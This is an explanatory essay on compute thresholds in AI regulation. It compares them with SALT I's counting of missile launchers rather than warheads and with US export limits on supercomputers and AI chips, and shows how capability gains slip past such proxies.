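# Compute thresholds and other proxies for AI progress, and how capability gains bypass them

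## How AI training is measured and why regulators count it

A compute threshold is an amount of computing used to train an AI model, above which the model's developer takes on a legal duty, such as notifying a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, set one at 10^26. Policymakers wanted to identify the small group of models most able to do harm. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so they chose a proxy, meaning something easier to observe that tends to go along with it. Compute is the best-known proxy for AI progress, but officials and companies have also used model size, chip speed and scores on standard tests.

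A developer can bypass any of these proxies, intentionally or not, by gaining capability through something the proxy leaves out. For compute, where this can happen depends on what is counted.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. During training, the developer feeds in text split into tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The model predicts each next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly more accurate. Each arithmetic step in this process, usually a multiplication or an addition, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training.

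Training compute is a total, though it is easily mistaken for a speed because chip makers advertise FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an early defence of using such thresholds, calculates that Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, one A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

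Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the model only predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and it acquires most of its general knowledge this way. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, answer in ways people prefer, and do better at particular skills such as coding. Inference is the use of the finished model. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but with hundreds of millions of users, the total can far exceed the computing used in training.

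When lawmakers wrote the first thresholds, pre-training used far more compute than everything else done before a model's release. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that fine-tuning on examples, one part of post-training, used about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. They put the post-training share at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning.

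### Six operations per parameter per token

For most purposes one short formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, so each token takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

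Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the ingredients. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure, which is nearly four times the European threshold and less than two-fifths of the American one. For OpenAI's older GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. These matches are limited evidence that the formula is accurate, because developers may well use it to calculate their published totals.

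A more independent check is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. In one of their examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, which is about 10^23 FLOP at half of an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations a second.

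Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission asks only that a developer's figure be accurate to within 30%. These margins are loose for a legal threshold, but models differ in compute by factors of hundreds or thousands, so the error matters only for the few models near the threshold. A bigger limitation is that the formula fits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the full parameter count overstates their compute.

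### Scaling laws

None of this would interest a regulator if more computing did not reliably buy a better model. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not met in training. Loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grew. For compute, used as efficiently as possible, the curve was roughly

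loss ∝ 1 / compute^0.05

With an exponent that small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. The regularity of the trends impressed people. Some held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as whether a network was deep or wide hardly mattered. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) later revised how a given compute budget should be spent, finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

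A developer can therefore estimate the results of a larger training run before paying for it, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. When choosing training data for Llama 3, for example, Meta trained several small models on a candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model trained on the same mixture would perform.

Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations between compute and loss, loss and capabilities, and capabilities and risk. Capabilities can appear abruptly while loss falls gradually. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Risk also depends on who gets access to a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which can be determined from information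 about a training run.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used the six-times rule to calculate the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, then compared it with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimate that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, and they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores.

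The higher figure comes from breaking down the scores of the top models at the start and end of the period. The compute used by top models grew about 5,000-fold over that time, and an input that grows that much will outweigh the others. The 32% figure better reflects the problem of a regulator who has to sort a varied set of models with one fixed threshold. Even among models from the same developer, the researchers found that those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. So compute seems to be a good guide to who is at the frontier, but a much poorer guide to what a particular model behind it can do.

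### Why regulators chose it anyway

Compute appeals to regulators largely because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, which the company has to budget for. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will cross the threshold. A government told at that point can ask for tighter security before there is a finished model to steal.

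Compute also has the advantage of being a single number. The Commission considers it infeasible to list every capability that a general-purpose model must have. In its guidelines, it defends compute because it combines model size and data volume into one figure that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", though it concedes in the same paragraph that compute is an imperfect proxy. A company can at least work out for itself whether the rule applies, which is harder with a standard like "highly capable".

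Cost is another reason regulators count compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^25 run would cost about $7 million and a 10^26 run $70 million, using what they call an optimistic rental price and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, put a 10^25 run at tens of millions of euros. On either estimate, the threshold spares universities and most small firms, as lawmakers wanted. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and the number of operations a dollar buys from AI chips had been doubling roughly every two years.

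Finally, outsiders could at least partly check the amount of compute a developer declares. Training on this scale needs large halls of specialised chips, which developers often rent, and the company that rents them out can see how many a customer used and for how long without looking at the customer's data or code. For now, outsiders mostly rely on the figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined, including the EU and the US, had an independent technical means of verifying reported compute.

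Heim and Koessler also claim that compute is hard to game. A developer could lower a model's benchmark score to escape a rule without making the model much weaker. Cutting compute does make the model weaker if the architecture and training method stay the same. This seems right, but a developer who finds a better method can cut compute and keep the capability. Heim and Koessler class that as natural progress rather than circumvention. This is a fair judgement of the developer's motives, but it does little to reassure a regulator worried about what the model can do.

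Researchers remain divided over compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favour them if governments run them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. Heim and Koessler would give compute a fairly modest role, using it to select models for closer examination and then choosing safeguards based on what that examination finds.

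### How a proxy fails

A threshold can miss a dangerous model (a false negative) or count a harmless one (a false positive). Some error is unavoidable because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a single cutoff. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a first indication that a model is general-purpose. They give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds this threshold but is not classified as general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

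Raising a compute threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. False negatives are harder to notice. A company that falls under a rule by mistake has reason to complain, but a dangerous model below the threshold triggers no notification or test, so the regulator may hear of it only after something has gone wrong. This is a problem for using compute as a first filter, because the closer review that follows can clear the false positives but never examines the false negatives.

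Even a well-placed threshold would not solve the problem, because people respond to it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, test scores track learning fairly well until a school's reputation depends on them and teachers start drilling for the test.

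Erben and colleagues expect something similar with compute. They warn that each legal definition creates an incentive for designs that technically comply but defeat the law's purpose, and that a threshold may also steer research towards methods that use less compute. But computing is expensive, so companies would want to use less of it even without a law, and the legal incentive may be small compared with the commercial one.

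Goodhart's law describes this sort of avoidance, in which a developer designs a model to stay under a compute threshold. For example, a developer might cut a planned training run from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 0.9 × 10^25 and make up the difference with better data. The rule caused this change, and a regulator might respond with a broader definition or with inspections.

A fixed compute threshold can also produce both false positives and false negatives as technology changes, even if nobody tries to evade it. Compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers ordinary ones too. Training methods also improve, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023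 and late 2024. As a result, stronger models can fall below the threshold.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that has become less reliable, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the compute used when a model runs now matter more than they did. The obvious fix is to update the compute threshold, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it, while a regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it.

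Sometimes the parties also leave a gap knowingly, because they could not agree to close it or could not measure what was in it. The Commission's guidelines contain a small example. Developers need not count the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data (training material produced by AI models), since such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Better measurement tools might close that gap, but only a new agreement can close one that exists because one side refused to give something up.

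These cases can look the same from outside. A strong model may fall just under a threshold because its developer aimed for that, because methods improved, or because the rule's drafters had agreed not to count whatever made it strong. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about when the rule took effect, when the developer settled its plans, and what each side knew and intended at the time.

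## Missile launchers and multiple warheads in the 1972 SALT I agreement

Historians can study the 1972 SALT I agreement through the many minutes and memos that the American government has since released. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow that resulted from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The Interim Agreement, intended to last five years while the two sides negotiated something fuller, restricted the missiles by counting their launchers, meaning the underground silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the submarine tubes for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Neither side had to count its warheads, the nuclear explosives that the missiles carry.

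### Why the two sides counted launchers

Under the agreement, each country checked on the other with its own "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase for reconnaissance satellites and other equipment that works from outside the other's territory. Satellites could photograph a silo or a missile submarine during construction, but the photographs could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record a White House discussion of July 1969 in which R. Jack Smith of the CIA told colleagues they all agreed that the United States could not verify a ban on deploying multiple warheads by itself.

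Inspectors would have had to look inside the missiles to count warheads. John McCloy, a presidential adviser on arms control, recalled at the same meeting that the Soviets had long treated inspection as espionage. He added that American officials had also been reluctant when they studied what they would have to show in return, and that the Soviet refusals had spared them from deciding.

| | ICBM launchers | SLBM launchers at signing | SLBM ceiling | Modern missile submarines, ceiling |
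|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 656 | 710 | 44 |
| Soviet Union | 1,618 | 740 | 950 | 62 |

The agreement forbids each side to start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but it does not state a number. The official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) gives a Soviet figure of 1,618, which is an American estimate of the silos in use or under construction.

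The submarine figures come from a protocol to the agreement, and some later accounts differ from it. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, gives the American ceiling as 744. The protocol sets 656 and 740 as starting levels, though other accounts treat them as ceilings. To go above these levels, a country had to retire an older launcher for each new submarine launcher. The United States had 54 old ICBMs it could trade, which would raise its submarine launchers from 656 to 710. Its total would be 1,710 launchers with or without the trade.

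The agreement did not cover bombers or mobile ICBMs. Both sides could also modernise their missiles, as long as they did not enlarge the silos by more than 10–15% or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. They never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation recorded its own definition and said it regretted that the Soviets would not accept a common one.

### One launcher, several targets

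The most important omission was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV. A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. A missile with MIRVs carries several of them on a small manoeuvring stage, which releases one warhead towards its target, then changes course and releases the next. Some older missiles also carried several warheads, but these all fell around the same target.

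Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile. An attacker must fire all 100 missiles to aim a warhead at every enemy silo. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker needs only 34 missiles (34 × 3 = 102) and keeps 66 in reserve. Warheads can miss or fail, so a careful attacker might aim two at each silo. That would take 67 three-warhead missiles, but would be impossible with 100 single-warhead missiles. Each side has 100 launchers in both cases, but multiple warheads give them both a reason to strike first.

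The real forces changed in much the same way. When the two governments signed the next agreement, SALT II, in 1979, they attached data on their launchers, which are in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The United States still had 1,054 ICBM launchers. Of these, 550 now held the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, so the force could strike

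550 × 3 + 504 × 1 = 2,154 targets

or about twice as many as before. Another 496 launchers with MIRVs were on submarines. At ten warheads each, the usual load of the Poseidon missile, they could reach 4,960 more targets. If the remaining 160 tubes count as one target each, the same 1,710 launchers that could once have struck 1,710 targets could now strike nearly 7,300.

Soviet ICBM launchers fell from 1,618 to 1,398 over the same period as the Soviets replaced old silos with submarine launch tubes. But 608 of the remaining launchers were for missiles with MIRVs, and the smallest such missile had flown with four warheads. Counting one warhead for each of the other 790 launchers, the force could carry at least 608 × 4 + 790 = 3,222 warheads, and probably many more, since the larger types had flown with six and ten. The number of launchers fell by 14% while the number of targets they could strike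 at least roughly doubled.

### Whether the gap was an oversight

The United States developed MIRVs as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and a cheap way to add firepower, not to get around a limit on launchers. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, almost five years before the talks began, and the first flight test followed in August 1968. The archives can show whether the negotiators understood what they were leaving out of the agreement.

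The historian Stephan Kieninger (2016) traces the argument through American documents in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. His title comes from Gerard Smith, who headed both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American delegation. Smith told the July 1969 meeting that an agreement that left some weapons unrestricted would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels." That June, his agency had worked out what this might mean for the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. It expected each SS-9 to carry up to eight warheads by 1978, so 400 missiles could send up to 3,200 warheads at the American silos.

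Smith wanted both sides to stop where they were, with no new launchers, MIRVs or missile defences. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, from June 1969, records Nixon calling the idea "propaganda" and "a gimmick", though he also asked why the United States should not stop testing for a year. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that a pause would hurt because the American MIRVs were not yet satisfactory. Smith said that in ten years both countries would be worse off with MIRVs.

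A ban on testing was the most practical way to close the gap. The United States could detect flight tests from outside the Soviet Union, and neither military was likely to rely on a weapon it had not tested. But a ban could work only until one side finished its tests, and the United States finished in the summer of 1970.

In April of that year the American delegation had proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded on-site inspection. The Soviet delegation proposed banning production and deployment, but not testing, and rejected inspection. The American proposal would have barred the Soviets from testing MIRVs before they had begun, while the Soviet proposal would have let them catch up on testing.

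Kieninger argues that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, included inspections so that the Soviets would refuse and Congress would be satisfied that the administration had tried. The verification problem the CIA had described was real, but it applied mainly to deployment. Kissinger's scientific advisers and McCloy's committee thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. McCloy complained to Nixon that the offer would almost guarantee another round of competition.

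Kissinger gave a different account in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay for Time magazine. He wrote that MIRVs were the only funded programme that could counter the Soviet build-up, that the administration doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and that the Soviets ignored American hints about a ban. The first two reasons fit the documents. The third is harder to accept, because Nixon had barred his delegation from raising MIRVs or exploring Soviet views on them in the opening round of talks in 1969.

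Kieninger works from American sources and concedes that nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's proposal. Still, both governments had proposed a MIRV ban in 1970 and then signed an agreement without one, so they left this gap knowingly. Kissinger presented it as an advantage, telling senators in June 1972 that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he thought the United States was ahead.

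### The case for the freeze

The administration argued that critics should compare the agreement with what would have happened without it. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which the website General Staff attributes to Kissinger's office, said that the United States had no plans for more ICBMs and could not have launched its next class of missile submarine before 1978. The Soviets were building eight or nine submarines a year, and at that rate they could have had 80 to 85 modern ones in five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement limited them to 62 modern submarines and 950 missiles, and it allowed the American MIRV programme to continue without restriction.

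The notes' basic argument is sound, although they were meant to help sell the agreement and acknowledge that the Soviets may not have planned any more ICBMs anyway. MIRVs made the argument stronger. The number of warheads a country can launch is the number of missiles multiplied by the warheads on each, so a limit on missiles still limits the total. Once a Soviet missile could carry ten warheads, every 100 silos the Soviets did not build meant 1,000 fewer warheads.

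Supporters also called the agreement a worthwhile first step. One critic replied that its benefits were "basically promissory" because they depended on later agreements that might never come (testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2022).

The public mostly compared launchers, and the Soviets had more of them. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, had warned the White House of this the day before the signing. He thought that only the most sophisticated 5% of Americans would accept the argument that the Soviets had an active building programme and the United States did not, and that the rest would ask why the United States had none. In June Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, told Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviets. According to the Nuclear Threat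 Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, Congress still passed a resolution that September urging the president not to accept lower levels than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty.

The American lead in warheads was also temporary. By March 1973 Kissinger was warning a colleague of "an unbelievable strategic problem" if the Soviets faced no limit on MIRVs. The Soviets began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974, and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their ICBMs. Their missiles had more throw weight (the payload a missile can deliver) than American ones, so each could carry more or larger warheads. The SS-18, which replaced the SS-9, flew with ten warheads, two more than Smith's agency had predicted.

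It is less certain how much danger this created. Pentagon civilians feared that a surprise attack could destroy the Minuteman force. The OSD Historical Office reports that the Air Force thought this fear grossly exaggerated, and that analysts on the National Security Council staff expected American missile submarines to deter an attack even if the silos became vulnerable. The agreement clearly failed to stop the growth in warheads, but this does not mean that either side came close to being able to win a nuclear war by striking first.

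### How later agreements counted MIRVs

Kissinger first offered the Soviets more launchers if the Americans could have more MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on equal ceilings for launchers and MIRVs. Each country could have up to 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers in total, and the Aerospace Corporation (2021) lists a sub-limit of 1,320 on systems with MIRVs.

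This brought MIRVs into the count, but only by launcher, so a missile with three warheads used up as much of the allowance as one with ten. The sub-limit also depended on each side knowing which of the other's missiles had MIRVs, but the accord did not require either side to provide that information. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kissinger (1975) listed the verification of MIRV limits first among the main issues left over from Vladivostok.

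The solution was to look at missile tests instead of silos. In July 1975 the Soviets agreed that if they had tested a type of missile with both single and multiple warheads, every deployed missile of that type would count as having MIRVs. CIA director William Colby told Ford that this would remove "a major ambiguity", according to minutes filed with Kissinger (1975), *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*. Submarines remained a problem because a country might put MIRVs on only some boats of the same class.

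SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, turned this into a general rule. If a country had developed and tested a launcher for missiles with MIRVs, all its launchers of that type counted towards the MIRV limit, whatever they held. The Soviets had flown the SS-19 with one warhead and with six, so every SS-19 silo counted. The treaty also counted all ICBM launchers in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas because of their location. The rule overcounted on purpose so that nobody had to open a missile to check its warheads.

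The negotiators also limited the warheads on each missile. Neither country could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had flown with. The limits were four for the Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The Minuteman III had flown with seven, but the United States promised to keep to the three it had deployed. To stop either side from practising the release of more warheads, the treaty counted each release manoeuvre in a test as a warhead, even if the missile released nothing.

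These limits were still generous. Within the totals, SALT II allowed 820 ICBM launchers with MIRVs, and a new type of missile could carry up to ten warheads. In principle, a country could have had 8,200 warheads on those launchers alone.

The rule could work only if each side let the other monitor its tests. Missiles in flight radio back measurements of their performance, called telemetry, and the other side could listen in. SALT II allowed a country to encrypt these signals unless doing so would impede verification. The parties also had to name their missile types with MIRVs, state the largest number of warheads each type had flown with, and keep an agreed list of launcher numbers up to date. SALT I had not required the Soviets to declare how many ICBMs they had.

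SALT II also changed the limit on silo size, because a larger silo can hold a larger missile with more warheads. SALT I had allowed silo "dimensions" to grow by 10–15%, without making clear whether this meant width, depth or both. Increasing both by 15% would increase the volume by 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II limited the increase in internal volume to 32%, the amount gained by making a silo 15% wider but no deeper (1.15² ≈ 1.32). It also banned covering silos with shelters that impeded verification.

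SALT II did not take legal effect because the US Senate never approved it. START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, was the first treaty in force to limit strategic warheads directly. PNND's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* gives its main limits as 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, of which 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. To calculate accountable warheads on missiles, the parties multiplied the number of deployed missiles of each type by a fixed number of warheads that the treaty attributed to that type. For instance, the Soviets could keep 154 heavy ICBMs, which counted as 1,540 warheads at ten each.

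An attributed warhead number is only useful if missiles do not secretly carry more. START I therefore required the parties to share telemetry from their missile tests and to admit inspectors to their missile bases, where the inspectors could choose a deployed missile and check that it held no more warheads than the number attributed to its type. In 1969 Smith had worried about how much secret design information the United States would have to reveal to inspectors. Under START I the host could cover the warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing how they were made.

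## Export limits on supercomputers and AI chips

In the 1990s, the United States limited exports of powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China, whose militaries could use them to design aircraft, submarines and weapons. American companies needed a licence to sell these countries any computer above a set speed. As with the launchers in SALT I, officials picked something they could count. They rated each computer separately, so a buyer could link several slower computers to do the work of a fast one. Since 2022 the government has limited exports of AI chips by similar methods and has had some of the same problems. Unlike compute thresholds, export limits mostly apply to the speed of the hardware.

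### Rating computers in MTOPS

From 1991 to 2006, the Commerce Department rated computers by composite theoretical performance, the most arithmetic a machine's design allowed it to do in a second. This was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers could work out a rating without running any software, and the government could check the calculation.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined this system several times. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) notes that a higher rating meant greater raw speed but not necessarily better performance on a particular task. Two years later, officials and manufacturers told GAO that the measure was out of date. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), it depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate and ignored factors like how quickly the processor could fetch data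 from memory.

In January 1996 President Bill Clinton divided countries into four tiers for computer exports. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 held the difficult cases, 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence for machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more, and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000 MTOPS.

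In August 2000 Clinton replaced these limits with a single limit of 28,000 MTOPS for tier 3. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), President George W. Bush raised the limit again in January 2002, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The civilian limit was then 27 times as high as it had been six years earlier.

Ordinary computers were getting faster, and the government did not think it could control products that companies sold by the tens of thousands. By August 2000 a single mass-market processor was rated at 3,000–4,000 MTOPS, well above the 1996 military limit. The government expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001, so it set the new limit slightly higher, at 28,000 MTOPS.

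This was a reasonable way to decide which computers the government could control, but not which were dangerous. A computer that could run a weapons simulation in 1996 could still run it in 2002. Congress had therefore required the president to report on every significant military use of computers up to each new limit. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found only 22 in the president's report.

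### Clusters of ordinary computers

The government could deal with faster processors by raising the limit, but clusters were harder to deal with. A cluster is a network of ordinary computers with software that divides a problem among them. According to a Commerce Department advisory committee, by May 1999 people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. That was two and a half times the limit the president set the following year. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

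Most people built clusters to save money rather than to avoid export limits. Linking the machines added only 10–30% to their cost, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming skills. A classified study in 1994 had warned the government that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the end of the decade.

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. Cluster operators also had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a supercomputer maker's software would have automated. A limit on individual machines could still work for problems that cannot be split into parts that run side by side. The figure of 70,000 MTOPS probably overstates the clusters' performance, since a rating that adds up the processors' speeds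 leaves out the time they spend exchanging results.

GAO concluded in its 1998 testimony *Export Controls* that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, so the limit did keep those countries from getting some individual computers. By 2000, however, GAO judged the system ineffective because a buyer no longer needed one powerful computer to get a lot of computing power.

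GAO collected twelve ideas for improving the controls, most of which would not have addressed clusters. The government could count processors, but experts did not agree on what a processor was. It could use a standard speed test, but manufacturers might design around the test. It could also require licences for any computer fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful, which would at least make the limit rise automatically.

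One proposal was to control the switches and interface cards that connect machines into clusters. Officials thought this would be extremely difficult because factories around the world made the equipment cheaply. GAO had also suggested rating each computer at the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to, but later reported that the departments had not examined this idea and planned no further action.

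### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, adopted it the following April. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) explains that the old formula had overrated machines built from ordinary processors and had become so complicated that experts could disagree about the result.

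Adjusted peak performance, or APP, is a weighted sum over the processors in a computer:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is how many trillion additions and multiplications a processor can perform each second on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The weights reflect the share of peak speed that each kind tended to reach on the applications of interest. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT).

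The guide's examples show that the new formula did little to address clusters. An ordinary processor of the time ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and produced two results per cycle, which gave it an APP of 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 such processors scored about 1.6 WT, more than twice the new limit of 0.75 WT for tier 3 countries.

A server with four of the same processors scored 0.00624 WT. A cluster of 256 of these servers connected by Ethernet, the standard office network, would also have 1,024 processors, but it would still score 0.00624 WT. The rules added up processors only if a specially designed network connected them. Otherwise, a cluster's score was that of its fastest server.

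The bureau did this deliberately and described it as consistent with past practice. It argues in its guide that APP restored the credibility of the controls by concentrating on specialised, high-end machines. That seems fair if the aim was to control those machines, but it did not answer GAO's complaint that a foreign military could get a lot of computing power without buying such a machine. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had still not fully given the reasons Congress required.

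### The October 2022 limits and the A800

APP was of little use for AI chips because it didn't count arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. Developers mostly train AI models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but much quicker to process. In October 2022 the bureau introduced a separate limit for AI chips going to China. It was the first in a series of rules meant to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing needed for frontier models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

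A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, was at least 4,800;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation puts arithmetic of different precisions on one scale. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The bureau evidently set both limits with the A100 in mind.

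The second condition in effect limited clusters. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange partial results, so slower links leave them idle for longer. Officials in 2000 had given up on controlling ordinary network equipment, but the fastest links between AI chips were part of the chips themselves, and Nvidia made most of those chips.

The rule's weakness was that it restricted only chips that met both conditions. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer and much faster H100 that also had a slower link. Both chips did 16-bit calculations as fast as the originals.

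The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. The density column refers to a measure that the bureau introduced in October 2023.

| Chip | Speed × bits | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
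| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

Nvidia designed the A800 to fit the limit and said openly that the chip complied with the rules, whereas people would have built the clusters of the 1990s even without export controls.

### Total processing performance and density

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It kept the product of speed and bits under a new name, total processing performance (TPP):

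TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so it counts as two operations. The H100 performs about 495 trillion of these steps a second with 16-bit numbers:

TPP = 2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, so the result is the same.

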